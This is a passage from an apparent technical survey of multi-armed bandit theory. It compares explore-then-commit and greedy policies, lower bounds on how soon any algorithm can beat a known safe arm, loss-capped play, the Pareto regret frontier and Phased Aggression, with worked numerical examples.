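The problem is easier when several arms tie for best. Ji, Di and colleagues (2026) show in *Bandits with Multiple Optimal Arms* that when A of the K arms are best, the smallest worst-case regret is of order (K − A)/√(KA) · √T, up to logarithmic factors. With five arms, going from one best arm to four divides this expression by eight. The player must know A at least roughly to benefit, and the result doesn't specify the constants, so it can't be used to calculate a break-even horizon.

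### What it costs to test first and commit

*On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies* (Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore, 2016) compares algorithms that commit to one arm after a test with algorithms that never commit, in a long game with two arms and normally distributed rewards of variance 1. For the best algorithm of each type, regret grows as a constant times (ln T)/Δ, with the following constants.

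| | Test of fixed length | Test that ends when the results are clear | No commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap known | 4 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Gap unknown | no suitable length | 4 | 2 |

If the gap is known, using the results to decide when to stop exploring cuts the regret constant by a factor of four. Committing to one arm after exploring doubles the constant compared with never committing, whether or not the player knows the gap.

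This factor comes from what the player learns about the better arm. The test plays both arms equally often, and before committing, the player must rule out the possibility that the apparent loser is better. If the gap is unknown, the hardest alternative to rule out moves each mean by Δ/2, to just past their midpoint. One play of each arm provides Δ²/4 of KL divergence against this alternative, and the player needs about ln T in total, which takes 4(ln T)/Δ² plays of each arm. A player who never commits keeps playing the apparent winner and learns its mean without adding regret. Only the other arm's mean is still in doubt, and it would have to move by the full Δ. Each play of that arm now provides Δ²/2, so half as many are enough.

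The comparison assumes that the player alternates between the arms during the test. Otherwise, UCB with a test that never ends would count as a committing strategy and there would be no penalty to prove, as the paper points out and Balsubramani repeats. With more arms the penalty can be smaller. If there are K arms, all inferior arms are equally bad and the player uses the most efficient test, the bound is 1 + 1/√(K − 1) times the Lai–Robbins limit, which is 2 times for two arms and 1.5 times for five.

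The factor of two arises only when the player has to compare unknown arms with each other. It disappears with one safe and one risky arm, because only the risky arm needs testing. If the risky arm is worse by Δ, a well-chosen stopping rule rejects it after about 2(ln T)/Δ² plays, which is as many as a player who never commits would give it. If the risky arm is better, testing it adds no regret.

The proved worst-case bounds give a very different ranking. For a known gap, the fixed-length test has regret of at most 2.04√T + Δ. The fully sequential algorithm has an eighth of the fixed-length test's regret in the limit, but its bound is 328√T + 5Δ. For an advantage of 0.1, the first bound guarantees a gain from about 420 rounds and the second from 10.8 million.

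Simulations with a gap of 0.2 and 400,000 runs confirmed the order in the first table for long games, but not for short ones. At short horizons, the test that ends when the results are clear did very well, even when the gap was not supplied. Garivier and colleagues found that other algorithms began to beat it only when TΔ² was much larger than 10, which means well over 1,000 rounds for a gap of 0.1. A player who mainly wants to get ahead of a known arm may therefore lose little by committing to one arm after such a test.

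*Double Explore-then-Commit* (2020) proves that a second round of testing removes the penalty as the number of rounds goes to infinity. In simulations by Zhou and colleagues with two arms and 1,200 rounds, the second round made almost no difference: average regret was 25.0, compared with 25.2 for a single test of fixed length. With five arms and 3,000 rounds, it raised average regret from 128 to 193.

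### Simulated regret

The table shows the average regret with five arms for some of the policies in a study by Zhou, Li and Wang, which compared 13 existing policies with new greedy ones. They drew 100 sets of success rates evenly between 0.01 and 0.99 and ran each policy 5,000 times on each set.

| Policy | 3,000 rounds | 8,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Regularised greedy, horizon known | 17.2 | 23.3 |
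| Optimistic Gittins index | 19.3 | 26.0 |
| Thompson sampling | 24.1 | 30.1 |
| MOSS | 40.8 | 53.8 |
| KL-UCB | 47.0 | 63.4 |
| UCB1 | 114 | 168 |
| Explore-then-commit | 128 | 238 |
| Greedy | 132 | 347 |

MOSS had a regret of 41 after 3,000 rounds. The bound from the shorter proof is 2,086, and the original bound is 6,001, twice the most any player could lose in that time. Part of the difference arises because the arms' random success rates usually leave wide gaps, whereas a worst-case bound must also cover gaps of about √(K/T), here 0.04. KL-UCB's result depends on the version tested. Zhou and colleagues used ln t + 3 ln(ln t) instead of ln t, which raises the threshold at 3,000 rounds from 8.0 to 14.2 and makes the player explore more.

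Zimmert and Seldin's simulations produced a similar ranking. They used one arm with mean (1 + Δ)/2 and all others with mean (1 − Δ)/2, and ran 100 repetitions of up to ten million rounds. Thompson sampling had the lowest regret, closely followed by Tsallis-INF with corrected estimates. The uncorrected version came third, clearly ahead of UCB1 and Exp3. In a second experiment, the gaps between the arms stayed fixed, but all the means rose and fell together in increasingly long phases. Thompson sampling and UCB1 then had almost linear regret, while Tsallis-INF was hardly affected.

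### Greedy rules for a limited horizon

The policy at the top of the table has linear regret in the long run if its settings stay fixed. After one play of each arm, the player always chooses the arm with the highest score

(S + α)/(N + β),

where S is the arm's number of successes, N its number of plays, and α and β are fixed numbers. The effect is as if every arm had begun with β extra plays and α extra successes. Zhou and colleagues require α/β to be at least as high as the best mean, so that little-tested arms look attractive. With β = 0, the score is the arm's average plus α/N. This bonus shrinks faster than UCB1's and never grows back, so the player eventually settles on one arm for good.

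Greedy regret has two parts, and the start-up part is about (K − 1) · (α − β · μ_best). Raising α increases this part linearly but exponentially reduces the probability of settling on a wrong arm.

In the five-arm example with α = 5 and β = 0, the bonus is smaller than the gap after 50 plays of the safe arm or 25 plays of a bad arm. Each inferior arm therefore adds about 5 units of regret, or 20 in total. Zhou and colleagues' formula gives a probability of 0.008 that the player settles on the safe arm and less than 1 in 100,000 that the player settles on a bad arm. After the start-up phase, regret grows by 0.0008 per round, and the expected surplus is positive from about 200 rounds, compared with an estimated 400 for UCB1.

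In the second version of the example, with gaps a tenth as large, the same α is too small to prevent frequent mistakes. According to the formula, the player has a 57 per cent chance of settling on the good arm, 24 per cent on the safe arm and 18 per cent on a bad arm. Regret then grows by about 0.006 per round. This is less than the advantage of 0.01, so on average the player is ahead from about 5,000 rounds. UCB1 needs an estimated 76,000. The greedy player also has less regret than UCB1 until roughly 350,000 rounds, after which it has more because its regret grows linearly. These figures are rough, since Zhou and colleagues derived their formula for large values of α and the gaps here are very small.

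A player can avoid linear growth by choosing a larger α for a longer game. A player who knew the means in the first version would choose α ≈ 5.6 for 10,000 rounds and α ≈ 11 for a million, and the estimated regret would rise only from 27 to 49. In practice the means are unknown, so Zhou and colleagues' horizon-aware rule estimates them from the results so far and recalculates α and β whenever the most-played arm's play count has doubled. A fully adaptive rule also replaces the unknown horizon with a growing guess. The regret theorem covers fixed values of α and β, so neither rule has a proven break-even horizon.

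The horizon-aware rule had lower regret than all 13 existing policies in each of the 24 settings tested, by 13.5 per cent on average compared with the best of them. The fully adaptive rule was 10.2 per cent better. The 13.5 per cent figure somewhat overstates the lead, because information-directed sampling, the strongest competitor in many settings, did not finish within the 24-hour limit in five of the 12 settings with five arms. In one group of settings, the lead rose from 8.4 to 20.5 per cent at the horizon where information-directed sampling no longer finished. Plain greedy play, with α = β = 0, did badly throughout. Its regret in the table grows almost in proportion to the horizon, at about 0.044 per round, so on average over those sets of arms it would beat a safe arm only if the best arm's advantage over the safe arm exceeded 0.044 per round.

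## 2013 to 2026: how soon any algorithm can get ahead

A better algorithm can greatly shorten the wait for a positive surplus, but no algorithm can eliminate it when most risky arms are worse than the safe one. The player has to find the good arm from random rewards, and each reward provides only limited information.

### Telling two means apart

Suppose a player has to decide, after n plays of a risky arm, whether its mean is 0.6 or 0.4. The player can make either of two errors. Bubeck, Perchet and Rigollet (2013), in *Bounded regret in stochastic multi-armed bandits*, base their lower limits on a standard result about such tests. Whatever method the player uses, the probabilities of the two errors add up to at least

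(1/2) · exp(−n · KL),

where KL is the divergence per play. For normal rewards with variance 1 and means that differ by d, KL is d²/2. For rewards of 1 or 0 with means near 1/2, it is about 2d². A player who wants each error to have a probability of at most 5 per cent therefore needs at least 3.2/d² plays in the first case and 0.8/d² in the second. No cleverer use of the rewards can lower these numbers.

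The minimum is 20 plays when the means are 0.4 and 0.6, and about 2,010 when they are 0.49 and 0.51. Balsubramani's sharper inequality, which uses a different measure of how much two distributions overlap, raises these minimums to 41 and about 4,150. Checking whether more than half of the plays succeeded takes about 65 and 6,760 plays, so the minimums have the right order of magnitude.

Most of this improvement disappears when the player can drop an arm as soon as it performs poorly. In Balsubramani's calculations with film ratings, the exponent was more than twice as good for a fixed number of plays, but only 1.03 to 1.40 times as good for KL-UCB and Thompson sampling after 3,000 rounds.

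### What it helps to know in advance

Bubeck and his co-authors asked how much regret remains if the player already knows something about the means. They assume rewards vary no more than a normal distribution with variance 1. In their simplest case, the player has two arms and knows the best mean and the gap Δ, but not which arm is which.

The player tries each arm once. After that, the player looks at the arm with the higher average and compares it with the midpoint of the two known means, μ_best − Δ/2. If the average is above the midpoint, the player chooses that arm. Otherwise the player plays both arms once and compares again. The regret of this policy never exceeds

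Δ + 16/Δ,

however long the game lasts.

The player can choose the worse arm in two cases. In the first, the worse arm's average is above the midpoint, although its mean is Δ/2 below. After s plays of that arm, the probability of this is at most exp(−sΔ²/8), and these probabilities add up to at most 8/Δ² over an endless game. In the second, the better arm's average has fallen below the midpoint, so the player tries both arms. Each such trial adds a reward to the better arm's record, so the same sum limits the expected number of trials to 8/Δ². Including the opening round, the player chooses the worse arm at most 1 + 16/Δ² times on average.

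For rewards between 0 and 1, the same proof gives a regret bound of Δ + 4/Δ. With a gap of Δ = 0.1, the bound is about 40, which guarantees a gain over the worse arm after 401 rounds. The number of rounds needed for this guarantee is still of order 1/Δ², even though regret stays bounded.

Bubeck and colleagues also prove that no policy can do much better. Even a player who sees both arms' rewards in every round has a regret of at least about 1/(4Δ) for one of the two ways to assign the means to the arms. They state this bound for every horizon, but it cannot hold for very short games, because the regret over T rounds is at most TΔ. Stopping the sum in the proof at round T gives a bound of (1 − exp(−TΔ²))/(4Δ), which is close to 1/(4Δ) once T is a few times 1/Δ².

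**Only the gap.** A player who knows the gap but not the best mean cannot keep regret bounded. The proof uses two problems. In both, the first arm always pays exactly 0. The second arm has normal rewards with mean −Δ in one problem and +Δ in the other. This is the safe-arm problem itself, with one risky arm and a known size of advantage or disadvantage. In at least one of the two problems,

R_T ≥ ln(TΔ²/2)/(4Δ).

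If the player could see both rewards in every round, regret would stay of order 1/Δ, so the logarithm is due to bandit feedback. In *UCB Revisited*, Auer and Ortner give a modified UCB algorithm whose regret is at most a constant times K · ln(TΔ²)/Δ, which is the same order for two arms.

*Explore First, Exploit Next*, by Garivier and colleagues, sharpens the lower bound and shows that the safe arm's rewards may have any distribution with mean 0. The new bound is about twice as large for long games and is also positive for short ones. For Δ = 0.1, it is 2.5 units after 100 rounds, 8.2 after 1,000 and 16 after 10,000, while the amount at stake, T · Δ, is 10, 100 and 1,000 units. The unavoidable loss therefore falls from a quarter of the stake at 1/Δ² rounds to less than 2 per cent at a hundred times that horizon. The stopping rules for a safe arm show that the player can limit the logarithmic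 part of the loss to cases where the risky arm is worse and there is nothing to gain.

The 2013 paper also contains a theorem for a player who knows the best mean but not the gap. In a note on the paper's web page, Bubeck and colleagues say that the proof is wrong and that they do not know whether the theorem is true. The theorem states that for every policy and every horizon T, there is a problem with some gap Δ on which regret is at least ln(T/139)/(2Δ).

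For any fixed gap, the best mean alone is enough to keep regret bounded. Lai and Robbins had already found such a strategy in 1984, and Garivier and colleagues give one with an explicit bound. An arm with n plays remains a candidate while its average is less than √(4(ln n)/n) below the known best mean. The player picks a candidate at random, or plays every arm once if there are none. Each inferior arm adds at most

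36 · ln(17/Δ)/Δ + 3Δ

to the regret over an endless game. This does not refute the disputed theorem, which allows the gap to shrink as the horizon grows. It does refute the simpler reading that regret must keep growing while the gap stays the same. With two arms, rewards between 0 and 1 and a gap of 0.1, the bound comes to 400 units, ten times as much as when the player also knows the gap.

Knowing the best mean helps even more when there is a safe arm, because the player can subtract μ0 from it to get the advantage g. If there is only one risky arm, the player then knows which arm to choose before the first round. If there are several, the player knows that a better arm exists but still has to find it.

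Bubeck and colleagues extend their policy to any number of arms for a player who knows the best mean, μ_best, and a positive lower limit ε on the smallest gap. Using ε in place of the gap in the two-arm policy could raise regret to the order of Δ/ε². The extended policy plays the arm with the highest average if that average is above μ_best − ε/2. Otherwise, it picks an arm at random, with each arm's probability inversely proportional to the square of how far its average falls below μ_best. The policy's regret is at most the sum, over the inferior arms, of Δ_i + (32/Δ_i) · ln(5/ε).

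In the five-arm example, a player who knows that the best mean is 0.6 can ignore the safe arm, which leaves three inferior arms, each with a gap of 0.2. If the player also knows this gap, the bound is about 304 units when adjusted for rewards between 0 and 1. This guarantees a gain after about 3,040 rounds, only slightly sooner than the 3,240 rounds for the loss-based version of Exp3, which requires neither the best mean nor the gap.

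### The first rounds

Garivier and colleagues proved that regret grows almost linearly at first in every bandit problem, under mild conditions that exclude algorithms which always choose the same arm. Earlier proofs covered only limited settings or specially chosen hard problems.

Their first theorem requires the player to give each best arm at least an equal share of the plays, T/K on average, in every problem and at every horizon. Then every inferior arm i satisfies

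E[N_i] ≥ (T/K) · (1 − √(2T · KL_i)),

where KL_i is again the smallest divergence from arm i to a permitted distribution with a higher mean than the best arm. Until round 1/(8 · KL_i), the arm therefore gets at least half of an equal share. To see why, imagine raising arm i's mean until it is the best arm. It must then receive at least T/K plays. As long as T · KL_i is small, the rewards hardly distinguish the two problems, so the player must also choose arm i nearly that often in the original one. The theorem says nothing about a safe arm, whose mean cannot be raised.

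Balsubramani solves the inequality in this proof exactly instead of approximating it. With x = T · KL_i, the bound becomes

E[N_i] ≥ (T/K) · (1 + x − √(x² + 2x)).

This is positive at every horizon, and it doubles the period in which the arm gets at least half of an equal share, to 1/(4 · KL_i) rounds. For a bad arm in the second version of the five-arm example, with mean 0.49 against 0.51, that period grows from 156 to 312 rounds. In the first version, it grows from one round to three.

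Neither period depends on the number of arms, though one would expect it to, because with more arms each gets fewer plays in the same number of rounds. Two further theorems of Garivier and colleagues account for this effect. The first requires the player to treat two best arms alike if they have the same reward distribution. Then, up to round K/(32 · KL), where KL is now the divergence from the inferior arm to a best arm, each inferior arm has either an equal share of the plays or, on average, at least half as many plays as the best arm.

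The other theorem also requires that making inferior arms worse must not reduce the plays of the best arms. The inferior arms together then get at least half the plays they would get if all arms were played equally. With one best arm, this holds until round K/(8 · KL), where KL is the divergence from the worst arm to the best. In the second version of the example, if the player treats the safe arm as unknown, the two theorems' guarantees last 195 and 781 rounds. Garivier and colleagues write that every good algorithm they could think of meets their conditions, including UCB, KL-UCB, Thompson sampling and Exp3.

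In their six-arm simulation of Thompson sampling, averaged over 500 runs, regret rose almost in a straight line at first. This linear phase was clearer on harder problems. The proved phase lasts 625 rounds with two arms whose mean rewards are 0.5 and 0.49, and 231 rounds for the worst of seven arms with means between 0.043 and 0.05. Over 1,000 runs, the average number of plays of the worst arm stayed between half and all of an equal share throughout the proved phase and for some time afterwards, so the real phase is probably longer.

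Garivier and colleagues warn that many applications may end before the transition to logarithmic growth is complete, especially with a large number of arms.

### One good arm among several bad ones

In the five-arm example, the player is ahead of the safe arm when the good arm gets more than half of the expected plays of the four risky arms. At the start its share can only be a quarter, because the player does not know which risky arm is good. The earliest possible break-even therefore depends on how quickly the player can use rewards to raise this share from a quarter to a half.

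Applying the last theorem to the four risky arms alone shows that the player cannot be ahead in the first two rounds, or in the first 238 with the smaller gaps. This calculation leaves out the safe arm, which a cautious player could use in most rounds. The information inequality behind the Lai–Robbins theorem gives a longer minimum that holds however the player uses the safe arm.

Suppose the good arm is equally likely to be any of the four risky arms, and the player shuffles these arms before starting, which does not change the average result. We can compare the real game with an imaginary one in which all four risky arms have mean 0.45, the average of their real means. In the imaginary game, each risky arm gets the same expected number of plays, n. The divergence from the imaginary to the real distribution is 0.0457 for the good arm and 0.0051 for each bad one, or 0.0611 in total. The complete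 records of the two games therefore have a divergence of 0.0611 · n.

Now pick one of the T rounds at random and note whether the player chose the safe arm, the good arm or a bad arm. In the imaginary game, the choice is a risky arm with probability 4n/T, and a quarter of those choices fall on the arm that is good in the real game. Let h be the good arm's share of the risky plays in the real game. Since a summary cannot have a larger divergence than the full record,

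0.0611 · n ≥ (4n/T) · kl(1/4, h).

The number n cancels, so it does not matter how often the player uses the safe arm. To be ahead, the player needs h to be greater than 1/2. Since kl(1/4, 1/2) is 0.131, T must then be greater than 4 × 0.131/0.0611, or about 8.6. So no algorithm can be ahead of the safe arm on average in the first eight rounds. With an advantage of 0.01 instead of 0.1, the minimum is about 870 rounds.

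This holds even for a player who knows all five means and only needs to find the good risky arm. The minimum also grows with the number of bad arms. For an advantage of 0.1 and one good arm, it is 128 rounds with 20 risky arms and 793 with 100. When the number m of risky arms is large and their means are near 1/2, the minimum is about 0.09 · m/g².

The calculation is a proof for the case where one risky arm's mean is g above the safe mean and all the others are g below it. For risky arms with varied means, K/g² is only a rule of thumb. The result also depends on averaging over the good arm's position, because a player who always starts with the first risky arm is ahead immediately if that arm is the good one.

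A player can come close to this minimum. Suppose the greedy player from the two-arm example, who gives up an arm for good once its failures outnumber its successes, picks one of the four risky arms at random. Adding up the probabilities of quitting in each round shows that the player is ahead on average from round 31. Before that, the expected deficit never exceeds 0.1 units. With an advantage of 0.01, the player is ahead on average from about round 2,100.

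Getting ahead so early reduces later gains. The player picks the good arm in only a quarter of games and abandons it in two thirds of those, so in the long run the surplus grows by only 0.008 units per round, reaching about 8 units after 1,000 rounds. According to Han and colleagues' formula, UCB1 should have a surplus of about 19 units by then, although it starts more slowly because it samples every arm.

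### From the minimum to the guarantee

The table compares these figures with the horizons from earlier sections. The estimates for the greedy rule and UCB1 come from approximate formulas, not from simulations of this example.

| Round at which the player is ahead of the safe arm | g = 0.1 | g = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Proved minimum for any algorithm | 9 | about 870 |
| Greedy play of one risky arm | 31 | about 2,100 |
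| Greedy rule with α = 5, estimated | 200 | 5,000 |
| UCB1, estimated | 400 | 76,000 |
| Shortest horizon from the worst-case bounds | 3,240 | 317,000 |
| UCB1, guaranteed | 19,800 | 2.98 million |

The shortest horizon from the worst-case bounds is about 360 times the proved minimum in both columns. Part of the difference comes from loose constants. Another part arises because the bounds must hold for every set of means and limit the loss against the best arm, while the one-arm greedy player only has to beat the safe arm in one arrangement. When the advantage shrinks tenfold, the horizon grows by a factor of roughly 70 to 100 in every row except those for the greedy rule and UCB1, which is consistent with the testing argument.

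A general inequality for finite horizons does not narrow this range from below. Balsubramani sharpens the one that showed why Robbins's 1952 requirement was too weak for a logarithmic lower bound. The two problems again differ only in arm i, which is inferior in the first and best in the second. Let e be the probability that the player chooses arm i in more than half of the rounds in the first problem, plus the probability that the player does not do so in the second. Then

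E[N_i] · KL ≥ ln(1/(e(2 − e))) ≥ ln(T · m/(4(R + R'))),

where R and R' are again the two regrets and m is the smaller of arm i's gap and its lead. The middle expression is new, but it improves on the older route to the same bound by at most ln 2.

The last expression is positive only if R + R' is less than a quarter of T · m. If arm i is the only risky arm, and is worse than the safe arm by g in one problem and better by g in the other, this requires the player to have already earned more than three quarters of the possible gain in the second problem. The inequality therefore gives no information about the rounds around break-even.

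Balsubramani tested it on film ratings, counting a rating of at least four stars as a success. The safe arm was the best film, with a known success rate of 0.859, and the risky arm was one of the next four. With an alternative that raised the risky film's rate to 0.869, the regret form gave a negative number of plays after 3,000 rounds for all four films, under both KL-UCB and Thompson sampling. Even with the most favourable alternative, it accounted for at most 7 per cent of the plays that KL-UCB gave the risky film. The information inequality accounted for 37 to 67 per cent when applied directly to the risky film's share of the plays.

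## 2015 to 2026: the price of a small loss against the known arm

A player who searches among mostly bad arms is behind the safe arm on average until break-even. Some players may care more about how large this deficit can get than about when it ends. They can set a loss cap B and require that the expected total reward never fall more than B below T · μ0, whatever the means of the risky arms. Always playing the safe arm satisfies any cap but never finds a better arm. Whether a player can also search while staying within the cap depends mainly on the feedback.

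### When the player sees every arm's reward

Under full information the player sees every arm's reward in each round, and so can study the risky arms while collecting the safe arm's rewards. Even so, standard algorithms can fall behind very simple alternatives. *Regret to the best vs. regret to the average* (Even-Dar, Kearns and colleagues, 2008) gives an example with two arms that take turns yielding 1 while the other yields 0. Both average half a unit per round. A player using exponential weights favours the arm that has just moved ahead, which then yields nothing in the next round. After 10,000 rounds with the usual learning rate, the player is about 29 units behind either arm.

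A lower learning rate reduces this loss but slows the search for the best arm. With two arms, many standard algorithms use only the difference between the arms' totals. Even-Dar and colleagues prove that for all such algorithms, the regret to the best arm multiplied by the regret to the average of the arms is at least of order T in the worst case.

One remedy is to favour some options from the start. In *Adaptive Online Prediction by Following the Perturbed Leader*, Hutter and Poland (2005) give each option i a complexity k_i, which corresponds to a prior weight of exp(−k_i). The regret to option i is then at most about 2√(2T · k_i) when k_i is large, so the guarantee is better against options with more weight. But even for an option with almost all the weight, their bounds still contain a term of order √T.

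Even-Dar and colleagues reduce the loss to a constant with a method called Phased Aggression. It works with any full-information algorithm, here called the learner, whose regret never exceeds a known number R. The player divides each round's stake between the safe arm and the learner's choice, or equivalently picks one at random. The learner's share starts at 1/R. A phase ends when the best arm's total reward within that phase is 2R ahead of the safe arm's. The player then restarts the learner and doubles its share. After about log₂ R phases, the share reaches 1 and stays there.

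In phase k the learner's share is 2^(k−1)/R. The learner falls at most R behind the safe arm, so the player loses at most 2^(k−1) in that phase. If the phase ends, the best arm is 2R ahead of the safe arm and the learner is within R of the best arm, so the player has gained at least 2^(k−1). By the start of phase k, the player has therefore gained at least 1 + 2 + … + 2^(k−2) = 2^(k−1) − 1 from the earlier phases. Since the player loses at most 2^(k−1) in the current phase, the total loss to the safe arm never exceeds 1.

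Phased Aggression's regret to the best arm is at most 2R(log₂ R + 1), where R is the regret bound of the learner it runs. For five arms and 5,000 rounds, exponential weights have R ≈ 64, so the learner starts with a share of 1/64 and the bound is 896. With full information and an advantage of 0.1 in the five-arm example, exponential weights alone guarantee a gain after about 80 rounds, while Phased Aggression needs about 21,000.

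A second algorithm in the same paper, D-Prod, guarantees a gain much sooner, after just over 3,000 rounds, and its loss relative to the safe arm is again at most about 1. The safe arm starts with nearly all the weight, and its weight never changes. After each round, the player multiplies every other arm's weight by 1 + η · (that arm's reward − the safe arm's reward), where η is a small learning rate.

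Some extra regret is unavoidable. Even-Dar and colleagues show that a player with regret of order √T to the best arm must, in the worst case, also have regret of order √T to the average, even with two arms. If the regret to the best arm is allowed to be larger by a factor of √(log₂ T)/10, the regret to the average still grows at least as fast as T^0.02. The player also cannot have constant regret to two different arms at once, since with two arms that would mean constant regret to the best one.

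### The frontier under bandit feedback

Under bandit feedback, the player has to give up a round of the safe arm for every observation of a risky one. Lattimore (2015), in *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits*, shows that protection then becomes very expensive. Let R_i be the player's largest expected shortfall against always playing arm i, over all sets of means that differ by at most 1. For the safe arm, this is the smallest loss cap that the player satisfies. Now suppose the player sets a target B_i for each arm, none of them above T. The targets are feasible if, for every arm i,

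B_i ≥ min{T, Σ T/B_j}, where the sum runs over all arms j other than i.

For normal rewards with variance 1, the numbers 8(R_i + K), capped at T, satisfy this condition for every algorithm. For any targets B_i that satisfy it, some algorithm achieves R_i ≤ 252 · B_i for every arm. The condition therefore describes the best possible combinations of worst-case regrets up to constant factors.

If all targets are equal, the smallest feasible value is √((K − 1)T), or 200 for five arms and 10,000 rounds. If a player lowers the safe arm's target to 50 and keeps the other four equal, those four must rise to at least 800. In general, if one target is B, at least one of the others must be (K − 1)T/B or more. Capping the regret to one arm at a constant therefore makes the regret to some other arm linear in T.

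The proof compares K problems. In the first, the favoured arm has mean 1/2 and every other arm k is worse by ε_k = 4R_k/T. In problem k, arm k is better than 1/2 by ε_k instead. The player must then choose arm k in at least three quarters of the rounds, or the regret would exceed R_k. In the first problem, the favoured arm must get at least three quarters of the rounds, which leaves at most a quarter for arm k. Only arm k's rewards differ between the two problems, so the player needs some multiple of 1/ε_k² plays of it to behave so differently. In the first problem each of these plays loses ε_k. Testing arm k therefore costs an amount of order 1/ε_k, or T/R_k, and adding up the arms gives the condition above. (One step of the printed proof omits a square, but the constant 8 leaves enough room for the correction.)

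The favoured arm has mean 1/2 in all K problems, so knowing its mean doesn't help. The noise in the rewards is essential, however, because without it a single play would reveal an arm's mean.

### Unbalanced MOSS

The algorithm that reaches the frontier is a variant of MOSS. The player sets m_i = (T/B_i)² and chooses the arm with the highest index

(average reward of arm i) + √((4/n_i) · max{ln(m_i/n_i), 0}) − B_i/T,

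where n_i is the number of plays of arm i so far. A small target favours an arm in two ways, because its bonus lasts longer and the player subtracts less from its index.

Lattimore simulated two arms over T = 5,000 rounds, with regret targets of T^(1/3) ≈ 17 for the favoured arm and T^(2/3) ≈ 292 for the other. Under Unbalanced MOSS, the other arm loses its exploration bonus after 292 plays, and its index is then 0.058 below its average reward. The favoured arm still has a bonus of 0.05 after 4,700 plays. Averaged over about 10,000 runs, Unbalanced MOSS had much lower regret than MOSS when the favoured arm was better, and much higher regret when it was worse.

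A second simulation used ten arms, also over 5,000 rounds. The targets were 71 for the first arm, 200 for the second, 400 for the third and so on up to 1,800 for the tenth. Equal targets would have been 212 each. As expected from these targets, Unbalanced MOSS did better than MOSS when the first or second arm was best and worse when any of the other eight was best.

The constant 252 is too large for the bound to be useful at such horizons. For a target of 17, the bound allows a loss of about 4,300 units in 5,000 rounds.

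### Which advantages a capped player can exploit

With one safe and one risky arm, a loss cap of B makes the worst-case regret to the risky arm at least of order T/B. If the risky arm's advantage per round is g, the best surplus the player can guarantee is T · g − T/B, ignoring constants, which is positive only if g is above 1/B. Both terms are proportional to T, so a longer horizon does not lower this threshold.

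The same threshold follows from the reward lost in a test. Recognising an arm that is worse by g takes about 1/g² plays, each losing g, for a total loss of about 1/g. A player who can lose at most B can therefore complete the test only if g is at least about 1/B.

Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm*, prove a version with explicit numbers for a safe arm that always returns 1/2 and a risky arm that returns 1 or 0, played over T rounds. Let B be the larger of 1 and the player's greatest expected loss to the safe arm when the risky arm is worse by at most 1/4. Then either B is at least √T/30, or the player's regret is at least T/(330B) when the risky arm is better by 1/(22B). If B is 10 and T is a million, the player must forgo at least 303 of a possible gain of about 4,545 in that case.

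The information inequality behind the Lai–Robbins theorem gives a much higher figure for the same two arms. If the risky arm is worse by g, the cap allows at most B/g plays of it on average. Each play provides about 8g² of KL divergence between the two cases, so the total is at most about 8gB, however long the game lasts. If the risky arm is better by g, the share of rounds in which the player chooses it can therefore be, over a long game, at most

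1 − ((1/2 − g)/(1/2 + g))^(2B) ≈ 1 − exp(−8gB).

This is also the largest share of the possible gain T · g that the player can get. In the example with B = 10 and a million rounds, it raises the minimum regret from 303 to about 3,100 units.

A player can reach this limit by starting with the risky arm and abandoning it permanently once its failures outnumber its successes by 2B. Each failure puts the player half a unit behind the safe arm and each success half a unit ahead, so the loss never exceeds B. By the gambler's ruin formula, the probability of never abandoning a risky arm that is better than the safe one equals the expression above. The greedy player in the earlier two-arm example, who leaves as soon as failures outnumber successes, is the case B = 1/2.

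| Loss cap B | g = 0.1 | g = 0.01 | g = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 7.7% | 0.8% |
| 10 | 99.97% | 55% | 7.7% |
| 100 | over 99.99% | 99.97% | 55% |

The table gives the largest share of the possible gain that a player can get under each of three caps. With one risky arm, any play of a better arm adds to the expected surplus, even if its advantage g is far below 1/B, but the share falls roughly in proportion to g. With a cap of 10, a player can get nearly all of the gain from an advantage of 0.1 but only about a thirteenth of it from an advantage of 0.001.

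For this pair of arms, the same rule's regret when the risky arm is better is at most T · g · exp(−8gB). This bound is largest at g = 1/(8B), where it is about T/(21.7B). With a cap of B = 10 and T = 10,000 rounds, that is about 46 units.

With several risky arms, the cap must cover testing all of them. In the five-arm example, a player with a cap of 10 could try the four risky arms one at a time in random order, dropping each when its failures outnumber its successes by five. The total loss again cannot exceed 10. The player eventually settles on the good arm with probability 0.87 if the advantage is 0.1, but only 0.18 if it is 0.01.

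### Why regret can still be logarithmic

The linear regret in these results is consistent with the logarithmic bounds for UCB1 and other algorithms. Those bounds apply to a fixed set of means as the horizon grows, but the hardest advantage for a capped player is of order 1/B, so it changes with the cap B. If the cap grows with the horizon T, the player can eventually exploit any fixed advantage g. With B = T^(1/3), this requires T of order 1/g³, or about 1,000 rounds for an advantage of 0.1 and a million for 0.01. With B = √T, it requires about 100 and 10,000 rounds, respectively.

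Lattimore proves that one algorithm can combine unequal targets with logarithmic regret. Its index resembles that of Unbalanced MOSS, but its bonus keeps rising with ln t, as UCB1's does. The worst-case regret to each arm is within a factor of order √(ln T) of that arm's target. For fixed means, regret is eventually of order Σ (ln T)/Δ_i, as for UCB1, if the best arm's target grows more slowly than T/√(ln T).

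An algorithm whose loss against the known arm never exceeds a constant B cannot have logarithmic regret on every problem, because the loss that the Lai–Robbins theorem requires on a worse arm eventually exceeds B.

### A baseline that already tries every arm

The situation changes if the familiar option is a random mixture of arms. For example, an online shop may already show each visitor a page chosen at random and want to do no worse. In *Best of Both Worlds*, Müller, Schneider and colleagues (2025) consider a mixture that gives each arm a probability of at least δ. Their algorithm's expected regret against the mixture is at most 1, and its regret against the best arm is of order √T/δ up to logarithmic factors. Both guarantees hold even if an opponent chooses the rewards.

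The motivation comes from repeated games. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses each move with probability 1/3 loses nothing on average against any opponent, but wins nothing against a weak one. A player using an ordinary learning algorithm can exploit a weak opponent but may lose an amount of order √T to a strong one. With the new algorithm, the player loses at most one unit in expectation and can still win an amount proportional to T from an opponent who keeps making the same mistakes.

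The algorithm is Phased Aggression with estimated rewards. As in Exp3, the player divides each observed loss by the probability of having chosen that arm. Until the last phase, the player follows the mixture with probability at least 1/2, so every arm has a probability of at least δ/2 and no estimate exceeds 2/δ. Without this bound, dividing by a tiny probability could produce an enormous estimate and end a phase by accident. The bound limits the learner's estimated regret in every possible run, which is necessary because the estimates determine when a phase ends. Gains from completed phases then cover all but one unit of the possible loss in the current phase.

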